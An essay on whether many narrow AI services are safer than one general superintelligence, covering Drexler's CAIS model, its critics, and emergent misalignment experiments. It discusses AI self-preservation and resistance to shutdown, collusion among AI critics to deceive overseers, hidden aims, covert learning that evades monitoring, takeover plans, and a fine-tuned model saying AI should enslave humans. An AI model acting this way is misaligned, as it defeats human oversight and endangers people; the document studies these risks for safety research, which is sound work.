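# Narrow AI systems, general superintelligence and existential risk

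## What makes an AI system narrow

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Chess programs are narrow, and so is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. A general system can do, or quickly learn to do, nearly every cognitive task that people do. Superintelligence, unless qualified, means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as a mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest".

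Researchers disagree about whether many narrow systems would endanger humanity less than one general superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, describes a speaker who argues that people can verify and control narrow systems, which can solve valuable problems without adding dangerous general capabilities. The speaker concludes that companies do not need to build superintelligence, and that many separate narrow systems are safer than concentrating superintelligence in one system. The counterargument is that a collection of narrow systems could include some that do AI research. The collection could then do that research by itself and, once people left the process, improve itself much as a general system would.

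Both answers depend on what "narrow" means, and people use the word for at least four different properties.

### Four properties under one word

An AI system is usually called narrow if it is competent at only a small range of tasks. Morris and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on levels of general AI, define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. How broad a system is therefore depends on the target. A chatbot that drafts contracts and debugs code passably is broad if the target is the performance of an unskilled adult, but may be very narrow if the target is that of a leading specialist. A narrow system can still be superhuman. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the Morris table that lists AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish as narrow systems in the top performance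 class, above all people.

An AI system can have a narrow task and still need broad knowledge. K. Eric Drexler (2019) makes the clearest case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A machine translator only turns one string of text into another, but to do that better than any person, it would need to draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of these. Drexler points to early signs of this in Google's translation systems, which encoded sentences with the same meaning in similar ways whatever language they came from. He thinks even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour if training focuses the system on translating. He leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation in this respect.

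The third property is autonomy, or how far a system acts without a person directing it. The fourth is the scope of its goal, which can be a bounded task that ends and uses limited resources, or an open-ended aim that always leaves more to do. Five familiar or easily imagined systems differ on these four properties.

| System | Breadth of competence | Breadth of knowledge | Autonomy | Scope of goal |
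|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | One game | Tool when it suggests a move, agent when it plays | One game |
| Google Maps | Route planning and related tasks | Roads, places and traffic | Tool | One route |
| Superhuman translator | One task | Very broad | Tool | One text |
| Self-driving car | Driving | Roads and the people on them | Agent | One trip |
| General chatbot used only for customer service | Broad in the model, narrow in use | Very broad | Tool if it only answers, agent if it can issue refunds | One customer's enquiry |

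A self-driving car can do far fewer things than a chatbot, yet it acts with more independence. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives AI systems rough scores from 0 to 5 on several scales. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, a chat model from 2022, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. The paper also scores efficacy, which is roughly how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. Two systems that are narrow by the usual definition score very differently on this scale. The Waymo car, which can run someone over, gets 4, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, gets 1 because its moves affect only a game.

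The chatbot row is hard to classify because the operator has restricted what people use the chatbot for, which doesn't restrict what it can do. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and setting its deployers give it, so a narrow profile can widen without any change to the model. If twenty firms each ran such a chatbot on the same foundation model (a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks), an observer could count twenty narrow systems or one general one. The second count matters for some failures, because shared models can produce correlated errors across deployments, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

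All five goals in the last column are bounded, which is typical of commercial products. But a goal can become open-ended while the task still sounds narrow. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observing, around 1990, that a system could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. In Drexler's own, more realistic example, someone gives a system full access to the internet, including other AI services, and trains it by trial and reward to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could increase that flow by betting on a fall in prices and then crashing a power grid. Its objective is a single figure, and it could use the other services for any skills it lacked.

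### Competence and the capacity to learn

The words "or quickly learn to do" make the definition of a general system ambiguous. Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate the ability to learn with the ability to perform, which everyday speech keeps apart. People call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for already performing well. If an illness stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still solve hard problems, and people would still call the expert intelligent.

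Learning and performing a task are hard to separate in people, but engineers routinely separate them in software. Developers can train a system with a learning algorithm, then release a fixed version that works without learning anything more. The same is true of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. The rewards shape the system's behaviour during training and play no part in its performance afterwards. Developers can also pool the experience of a million cars, train on all of it centrally, and send the improved software back to every car.

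"General" could therefore describe a fixed system that might perform thousands of tasks well but be unable to learn another, or a learning algorithm that might be able to acquire any one of those skills but has none of them before training. Drexler adds that limits on time, data and computing power prevent such an algorithm from acquiring all of them.

The distinction matters for safety because engineers can test a fixed version before they release it, while a system that keeps learning may change after the test. This is a real advantage for narrow products, but it is smaller than it looks because the development process that produces the next version can still learn. While people run that process, it is ordinary engineering. The second answer to the question about narrow systems starts from the possibility that people might no longer be the ones running it.

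### Tools and agents

Here, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas a tool returns information or a proposal and leaves the action to a person. Others use "agent" more loosely, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI's definition emphasises independence in accomplishing tasks for a user, while Anthropic's emphasises language models that direct their own processes and use of tools.

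Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defined the distinction between tools and agents precisely in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky described each kind of system as a program with two steps. Both kinds first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then reports the calculation in a form the user can follow, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions also score well, whereas an agent executes A.

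Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore the suggestion, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver into accepting it. Karnofsky thought that most software could either display its results or act on them. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with scores. Likewise, a current language model can describe an investment strategy, while an agent can place the trades, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) observes. According to that study, a system's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it can access.

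Neither of the two steps refers to breadth, so a chess engine that plays its own moves is a narrow agent. Karnofsky also believed that a general tool was possible, and that it would be extremely useful and much safer than a general agent. Some of his readers doubted the claim about safety. One commenter on his original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, accepted that a tool might be somewhat safer but thought that getting its mathematics right would be hardly easier than for an agent. Another pointed out that driving directions are easy to judge but a large and complicated plan is not, and that someone who carries out such a plan without understanding it may do great damage. I find the second objection harder to answer, because it applies even if the program works exactly as Karnofsky described. His safeguard is the person between the two steps, who provides very little protection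 by approving whatever appears on the screen. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, also raises an economic worry, arguing that competition favours agents.

### How the standard threat model combines these properties

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A terrible accident from which civilisation recovers does not meet this definition. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some writers restrict the term to extinction, while others extend it to any large risk to the species. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a system can have serious effects on society without outperforming people in every domain, but that a claim of existential risk also needs a credible path to a specified permanent outcome that accounts for safeguards and the chances of recovery.

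The classic path starts from convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any long-term goal. For example, a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips will act to prevent being switched off if it predicts that this would mean fewer paperclips. It doesn't need anything like fear to do so. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. Bostrom later listed five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

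Bostrom's argument covers a wide range of goals, but not all of them, and Drexler stresses that it applies only to goals that concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and however intelligent it is, effort spent on gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would make its translations worse. Karnofsky raised the more basic objection that Omohundro assumes agency without arguing for it, by defining an AI as something that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them. These points make autonomy and the scope of the goal more important than breadth of competence for this part of the threat. The argument applies, at least in principle, to a narrow system with an open-ended aim, but not to a system with very broad knowledge and a bounded task.

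The other part of the path is the intelligence explosion, an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. He wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In the best-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote Good's conclusion that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile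 enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition is stronger than his argument requires. Of all the intellectual activities it covers, the argument depends only on designing machines, so a machine that surpassed people at that and little else would be enough to start the process.

The standard threat model combines an open-ended goal, agency, generality and self-improvement in one machine. Pursuing an open-ended goal gives the machine a reason to resist people. It needs to be general because defeating human opposition would require skill in persuasion, computer security, engineering and many other fields. Rapid self-improvement would leave people little time to notice and respond. Separate systems would not need to coordinate, because the system that improves itself also has the goal and takes the actions.

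Drexler questions the assumption that advanced AI must take the form of a single general agent. He argues that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as chip design and the development of training algorithms, and that none of them requires competence at everything. His alternative is a large set of bounded services. Karnofsky likewise denied that self-improvement implies agency. He argued that people could run a general tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, after which the process would stop and they would have a better tool.

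Good was less committed to the idea of a single machine than his famous definition suggests. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also expected separate machines to communicate so efficiently that they could act as one. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

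## Drexler's case for many bounded services

I. J. Good thought that several machines linked tightly enough would count as one. Drexler starts from the opposite case, in which the parts of an advanced AI system stay separate, with clear boundaries between them. He calls his model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He argues that such a collection could do whatever people might want from a superintelligence, without anyone having to build a single machine with far-reaching goals of its own.

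Drexler is an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with him over several months, points out a parallel between that work and CAIS. Drexler promoted manufacturing with atomic precision over machines that copy themselves, and he similarly proposes AI technology that keeps improving without a machine that improves itself.

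### Services and the service of making them

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The system delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. In a self-driving car, for example, separate components recognise what is on the road, plan a path and steer, each providing a service to the rest of the car. The definition covers what a system delivers and leaves open how it works inside. Drexler takes this approach from software engineering, where designers decide what a component must do and then look for a way to build it. Writers on AI risk had mostly worked in the other direction, imagining a powerful system and then asking how it would behave.

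A service can also be an agent, as a whole self-driving car is. Unlike the machine in the standard threat model, such a service has a task that ends.

Drexler's model case is machine translation, a small task that can draw on almost unlimited knowledge. He writes the translator as a function, T: string → string, which takes in a sentence or a book, returns a translation, and then stops. Building a translator is also a bounded task. Given training texts, a computing budget and a deadline, the development process delivers a translator and ends. Nobody has to formally define a good translation, because the training texts and the measures of quality and cost define it in practice.

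A fixed list of services cannot handle every task that nobody foresaw, so Drexler includes a service that develops new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres and no existing service can do it. The development service would interpret the request, clarify it with the hospital, suggest designs, and then train a new system or assemble one from existing parts. It would test the result, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Each of these steps is itself a bounded task that a more specialised system could perform. Drexler suggests routing requests by representing tasks and services as points in a mathematical space. A request would go to a service close to it, or to a development service if nothing suitable is nearby.

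Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. For an AI system that works for clients, a capability is a service it could provide, so a collection of systems with an open-ended ability to create services meets the definition. The system that builds a new service doesn't have to change itself, and no system in the collection has to be able to do everything.

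In a 2018 talk, Drexler said the "C" in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He wanted a different term because people who say "AGI" tend to mean an agent. In the report, he calls the two letters effectively equivalent by definition. By this definition, anyone who says a general agent could provide something that CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or must argue that the model is infeasible or incoherent.

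A complete collection of AI services would, by definition, cover every task, but the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone could build one or that it would keep up with a unified system. Those tasks include harmful ones, and Drexler says that fully developed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) could provide the service of building dangerous general agents. If the collection is safer than a single superintelligence, it must be because of how its parts work and how people arrange them.

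### What Drexler predicts and what he recommends

Drexler presents CAIS both as a description of where AI is heading and as advice to developers. He considers it fortunate that the two agree, since developers are more likely to adopt safety measures that fit what they already do. But they are separate claims, because developers could build services for years, as he predicts, and still ignore the precautions he recommends.

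Drexler extrapolates from the AI development of the time, in which developers were building systems for particular tasks and automating a growing share of their own research. He expects this to continue, with services outperforming people at more and more tasks. He also expects such services to arrive, or at least to be readily achievable, before any superintelligent general agent. But he writes that so many people want to build a general agent that it seems likely to happen unless someone actively prevents it.

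Drexler recommends that, before then, developers keep the systems that build AI separate from the products, give the products bounded tasks, and have diverse systems criticise one another's proposals. They should also build services that make other systems safer, such as a model that predicts whether people would approve of an action. Developers could train this model on news, fiction, law and advice columns, then invite the public to fool it with difficult cases. Other systems could check their plans with it before acting. Drexler hopes that such services, together with superhuman security systems, could restrain a dangerous agent that appeared later.

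That hope depends on events happening in the predicted order, with enough time between them for people to prepare. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had read the report in draft, asked where that time would come from. Once powerful services exist, someone could connect a few of them to make an agent, or use them to design one. The report's nearest answer is that general agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs. Drexler softened this claim in 2023, when he wrote that language models had made general agents more directly accessible than people had thought. The advice to build defences early still applies, but there may be much less time to follow it.

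### Why the collection might be safer

Drexler spreads his safety argument over many short chapters. It comes down to four premises:

1. Optimising a system for a bounded task gives it no use for power or self-preservation.
2. Developers can freeze a trained system, so that it does not change in use.
3. People can inspect the traffic between services even when each service is opaque.
4. Independent systems can check one another, because collusion among them is fragile.

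The other three premises offer some protection against services that turn out to have dangerous aims, so they would matter much less if the first premise held for every service.

### Bounded tasks and the use of power

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. People usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent system could have a harmful goal. Drexler points out that the thesis equally allows such a system to have a bounded goal, such as translating a page, and that this goal would give it no convergent instrumental goals.

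He then argues that optimisation makes such a system safer. Features that suit a vehicle to one job get in the way of others, so a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. An efficient translation system will likewise contain no route planner, which would use computing power without improving the translations. During training, developers can strengthen this effect by treating computation as more expensive than it really is. In Drexler's view, the harder they optimise, the less capacity the system's components have for anything outside their tasks, such as planning to take over the world.

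The argument holds only if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and the objective penalises resource use and unintended effects on people. Without those conditions, stronger optimisation makes the outcome worse, as in Drexler's example of a system that maximises the flow of money into certain accounts.

Even a well-chosen objective may not be enough, because training selects systems for their results, and good results do not show which goal produced them. A system could score well on bounded tasks while pursuing some wider aim it acquired in training. Researchers call this the problem of inner optimisers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who corresponded with Drexler about the report, thought it reasonable to expect systems that specialise in bounded tasks, but said he would still worry about inner optimisers. Ngo points out that many machine learning researchers expect to reach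 superhuman general AI by training agents that interact freely with simulated worlds. Using those agents as services would not make their goals bounded.

Drexler replies that human-like skills do not imply human-like goals. A system can learn through curiosity and free exploration, and developers can then apply its skills to tasks with a definite end. If they distrust the system, they can use it to produce compact successors that can still learn but lack the information and goals that would make them dangerous. He grants that human-like training carries special risks. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships and making conversations as long as possible.

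Cost pressure is a convincing reason to expect a translation system to contain no route planner. It is a weaker safeguard when the task itself requires long-range planning and a good understanding of people, because a system with a hidden aim could use the same abilities to pursue it. The premise is therefore more secure for short, specialised jobs than for a service that manages a year-long project.

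It also applies only to individual services, not to the whole collection, which Drexler expects to drift toward most of the aims on Bostrom's list. People scrap software that fails and keep software that works, security services protect programs against tampering, competition drives technology forward, and useful services earn resources. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the growth of plants toward light, and thinks they don't amount to a will, just as similar tendencies in an economy don't. The distinction is fair, but economies have done a great deal of damage without having a will.

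### Frozen systems that can still learn

Drexler sees another advantage in freezing a system besides easier testing. A fixed system with no memory handles each request as if it were the first, so it cannot gather knowledge over thousands of requests or carry a plan from one to the next. Computers store memory separately from the programs that use it, so developers can choose what a service retains and restore the service to a saved state after each job.

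Shah objected that a system can learn without any change to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training can produce a system that has learned how to learn. If that system can also store information in an external memory, it can keep learning and planning while its parameters stay fixed. Language models can now often pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters.

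Two years later, Shah returned to the point and found it even more persuasive. Drexler is right that a system must learn about a field before it can act competently in it, but people might not notice the learning. Instead of learning to seize power by trial and error, a system could make a plan, identify the subjects it needed to know, and read about them until it was confident of success. If the plan involved a pandemic, it might read genetics textbooks, which an observer could easily mistake for ordinary study.

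Drexler's best reply is to restrict memory as well as parameters. He noted in 2023 that persistent memory and communication between models are both optional. This works well for a translation service, which needs nothing from earlier jobs. A service that spends weeks on an engineering project is harder to restrict, because it would be of little use if it forgot everything each hour, and a single long job gives it plenty of time to learn. Ngo also sees an economic reason to loosen the restrictions, since developers wouldn't have to retrain a system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do. He thinks that kind of learning fits poorly into CAIS. Most of the safety that Drexler attributes to freezing parameters therefore comes from short jobs and empty memories, which developers would have to give up to make services more versatile.

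### Watching the traffic between services

Modern AI systems are neural networks, and people mostly cannot interpret their internal calculations. Drexler does not count on this changing, and relies instead on what people can know about a component from the outside. Information missing from a system's training and inputs will also be missing from its outputs, except for what the system can infer, and inference has limits. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. The same limits hold when components work together, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever code the components use to communicate.

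Developers can also learn what a system is working on by logging its calls to other services, which Drexler calls a kind of "mind reading". A system that has access to an efficient chemistry service throughout its training will tend not to develop equivalent abilities of its own, so it will have to call that service whenever it needs chemistry. A system that organises food production would have ordinary reasons to use services for preparing and delivering food. If it began to use one for synthesising neurotoxins, people could spot the problem in the log even if nobody understood the system's internal calculations.

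These methods need clear boundaries between services, and Shah expects competition to erode those boundaries. He argues that a single system trained end to end, from raw input to final result without separate stages, will outperform a collection of separate parts on any given task once it has enough data, computing power and capacity. Harder tasks require more of all three, so collections of parts would handle the most complex tasks at any given time, while unified systems would gradually take over the easier ones. Shah points out that this has already happened in computer vision and language processing.

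In his correspondence with Shah, Drexler accepted that services might exchange information as lists of numbers that people cannot read, and that developers might jointly train services that are often used together. Shah answered that more integration would make it harder to tell what information a service has and whether it is behaving maliciously. Logs of which service called which would still exist, but people could learn less from them.

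Drexler's main defence is that there is no single task on which developers could train a universal system. In the 2018 talk, he asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the movements of tennis-playing robots. In the report, he adds that separate components can draw on wider experience. He notes that children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a car would benefit from a model of human behaviour learned from more than driving.

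Language models are an answer to Drexler's question about the single task. They can be trained on one objective, predicting the next word of any text, that covers both chemistry and Greek. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that these models show how one system can have broad abilities, and that this significantly, though not decisively, undercuts his claim that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. People can still inspect what passes between services wherever developers keep them separate, but there is less reason than in 2019 to expect that efficiency alone will lead developers to do so.

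### Independent checks and the fragility of collusion

Drexler proposes a way to get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems that nobody trusts individually: put the same question to several of them and have others criticise the answers. He described the idea around 1990 to Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, but took more than 25 years to write it up. The standard objection is that the systems would collude to deceive the people asking. Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances, most of which are controlled by the people who design the arrangement.

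| Circumstance | Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Partial collusion still succeeds | Collusion fails |
| Similarity of the systems | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that all can observe | One-off, with most actions hidden |
| Common knowledge of the circumstances | Present | Absent |

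Drexler argues that good engineering already favours using diverse AI systems and restricting their memory and information. Several diverse systems will propose better answers than one, and diverse critics will find more mistakes. Developers can apply fixed copies without memory to each problem, so no system can reward another for past cooperation. They can also give each system only the information relevant to its task. Under these conditions, a single honest critic could expose a deception, and adding more untrusted systems could make the arrangement safer.

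A group of critics is more likely to catch deception if the critics are diverse. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive answer, and each has an even chance of missing the deception. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. If the critics are identical copies that make identical mistakes, the probability is one in two. Critics built on the same foundation model would probably fall somewhere in between.

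Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems in near isolation infer that others like them exist and settle on a common plan without communicating. He replies that systems capable of this would also infer the existence of systems unlike them, including specialised critics and judges with opposed objectives, and would recognise that deception was risky. This answer is reasonable if the critics really are different, but weak if the systems have good reason to believe that they are all nearly identical.

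Tacit collusion is a more ordinary problem, because it requires neither a secret agreement nor superhuman inference. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that day, but its rival matches the cut and both earn 5 a day from then on. The first shop gains 5 once and loses 5 on every later day, so in a lasting market neither has much reason to cut its price. Customers pay more even though the shops never communicated. Two AI pricing services could reach the same result.

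Drexler notes that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt to another system's purpose, but that would not prevent this. "Charge whatever the competitor charged yesterday" is a fixed rule, and it punishes every price cut. The market also has several features from the middle column of the table: few participants, repeated decisions, and public prices. Drexler could fairly reply that he is proposing a panel of question-answering systems, whose designers can make the decisions one-off and hide the actions. His argument is strong for such a panel, but it doesn't automatically extend to services that are owned by different companies and deal with one another daily. A comprehensive collection would probably include a great many of those.

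### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo sums up his objections to CAIS as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo uses the writing of his own commentary as an example of why weak services are hard to combine. Nearly all the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on wide background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how several services could divide up the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that did understand it could pass that understanding to another that wrote essays. Ngo accepts that a general AI system might contain modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because he expects arrangements that emerge from training to work much better.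 He adds that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination could be unsafe in all the standard ways.

People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, merging the services would be more efficient. Drexler's favourite example provides some evidence for this. He reports that Google trained one network to translate between twelve pairs of languages, using no more parameters than a network for a single pair, and that it performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. The merged system is still a bounded service, because it only translates, but it does the work of twelve single-pair systems. A developer who found merging worthwhile for languages might find it worthwhile for other tasks.

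The danger of powerful services is clearest in the overseer, the service that coordinates the rest. Ngo argues that an overseer that could combine modules to perform new tasks well would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning, and perhaps jobs of almost unlimited length to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it pursued goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. In that case they disagree about whether an overseer made of separate parts could compete with a unified one, which is the same problem that weak services raise.

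The dilemma would be much weaker if some intermediate level of power were both safe enough and competitive enough, and Ngo offers no measurements to rule that out. He agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. For example, software might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding the law as people do. He considers CAIS a good model of the early steps toward general AI, but a worse model of the period that worries him most.

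Ngo nonetheless thinks that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one. But he expects unified agents to overtake it eventually, because they would be more efficient internally and work harder at improving themselves, and he doubts that global coordination could prevent people from building them. He concludes, less confidently than in his other claims, that technical researchers should concentrate on unified agents. Someone can accept that services are safer and still consider them the wrong thing to study, because a small proportional cut to a large risk can remove more risk than a large proportional cut to a small one. In a hypothetical case, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5.

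### The risks that remain

Drexler titles one chapter of his report "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Some of these risks come from people who use services exactly as intended. Advanced services could help malicious people do harm in ways nobody has yet imagined, although they could also help others detect and resist it. Even without malice, one party's service can threaten another's jobs, privacy or military security. Drexler expects such conflicts to be hard to resolve because both sides may have legitimate interests.

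Other services could harm the people who choose them. Drexler mentions comfortable filter bubbles, games that AI has made more addictive, and messages that developers optimise for appeal without regard to truth. Bounding the task does not prevent these harms, since a service can finish every job on time and still leave its users worse off. He suspects that some of the resulting questions about values and policy may be intractable.

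The remaining risks are closer to the standard threat model. People could use services to build dangerous general agents, or deliberately build adaptive ones with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Interactions among services could also produce unintended agent-like behaviour. Drexler sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and points out that blind evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He therefore wants research on designing stable and transparent collections of services, and on recognising the conditions in which agent-like behaviour appears.

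In his 2018 talk, Drexler worried more about how people would use AI than about what AI would do by itself. His greatest fear for the following 10 to 20 years was instability. AI propaganda might swing elections, an arms race might lead to nuclear war, or someone might release a hacking system that crippled the world's computers. He thought it much less likely that an AI system would try to take over the world. To succeed, it would have to overthrow the government of China, probably at the first attempt, while facing surveillance and AI of unknown strength. Drexler argued that an intelligent system would regard this as a bad plan. His argument depends on governments having AI roughly as capable as the attacker's, and it would be much weaker if one country or company had gained a large lead in secret.

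### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, Drexler reviewed most of the report and concluded that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, though the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but developers were instead adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts. He learned from this that general abilities can make specialised services easier to create.

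Some of the changes reassured him. Language models had acquired a broad knowledge of the world with little or no practice at acting in it, so he worried less about extensive trial-and-error training in realistic environments. That reason for reassurance is now weaker, because developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily to train language models as agents. He also noted that his proposed predictor of human approval now existed in rough form, since a language model can predict that most people would object to a plan. A system that at least tries to serve people could consult such a model and reject plans that involve obvious crimes.

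Drexler was troubled that a language model can imitate many kinds of people and characters, and could therefore act out the worst kind of AI agent, whether or not it had any goals before someone prompted it. Depending on the prompt, the same model might pursue a bounded task or propose a plan for world conquest. This weakens the first premise of the safety argument. Drexler had expected optimisation to remove the abilities a service didn't need, but developers were now building services on models with many unneeded abilities.

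Drexler still favoured structured collections of AI services over unified agents. He expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models. In time, he thought, they would do everything a well-behaved general agent would do, while remaining easier to monitor and correct. Their goals would be diffuse and bounded, so he thought their failures would be milder than a unified agent's. He expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

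## Whether narrow systems stay narrow and harmless

People who favour many narrow systems usually assume that training a system for a narrow job gives it narrow behaviour, and that a system with only narrow abilities cannot do catastrophic harm. Drexler made a strong version of the first assumption, arguing that optimising a service for a bounded task would remove whatever the task did not need. He did not make the second, because he expected malicious people to misuse services. Developers now usually make specialised models by adapting a foundation model, and experiments since 2025 have tested the first assumption on models made this way.

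### A model trained to write bad code

Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and several colleagues found the best-known evidence against the first assumption by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training it further on a small specialised dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each followed by a reply with a security flaw. Nothing in the dataset marked the code as insecure, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The team posted the work in February 2025, and *Nature* published it in January 2026.

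The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the team intended. But it also gave misaligned answers, roughly those hostile or dangerous to people, about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The original model's rate was 0%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper. When researchers asked the fine-tuned model for philosophical thoughts, for example, it answered that AI should enslave humans. On a larger set of questions, its rate of misaligned answers was 5.9%. Betley and his colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

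The model still refused to give a napalm recipe, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests also gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than this model did. In another version of the experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The replies still contained insecure code, but the team found no emergent misalignment, so the effect seems to depend on what the reply implies about the assistant that wrote it.

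Researchers at OpenAI suggested that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong medical advice amplifies an immoral one. If so, a model that praises violence after this fine-tuning learned to do so from the original text, and the narrow dataset only made the behavior more likely.

### How reliably narrow training spreads

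The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause it, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside each dataset's subject. Their score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is how often a model misbehaved before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, so a model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, and the other six scored between 0.079 and 0.306. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero.

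The results at both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been ordinary mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method did not reach an important part of 48 of its 64 layers, so its apparent resistance might not hold under a different method.

The original insecure-code dataset had surprisingly little effect on these models. After training on it, their average misalignment rate was 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies copy from Betley's team, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18, a change those questions did not detect. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, one of them with 397 billion parameters. Betley's team had also seen weaker effects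 in smaller models. Model size may therefore matter for this dataset, though Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size across all thirteen.

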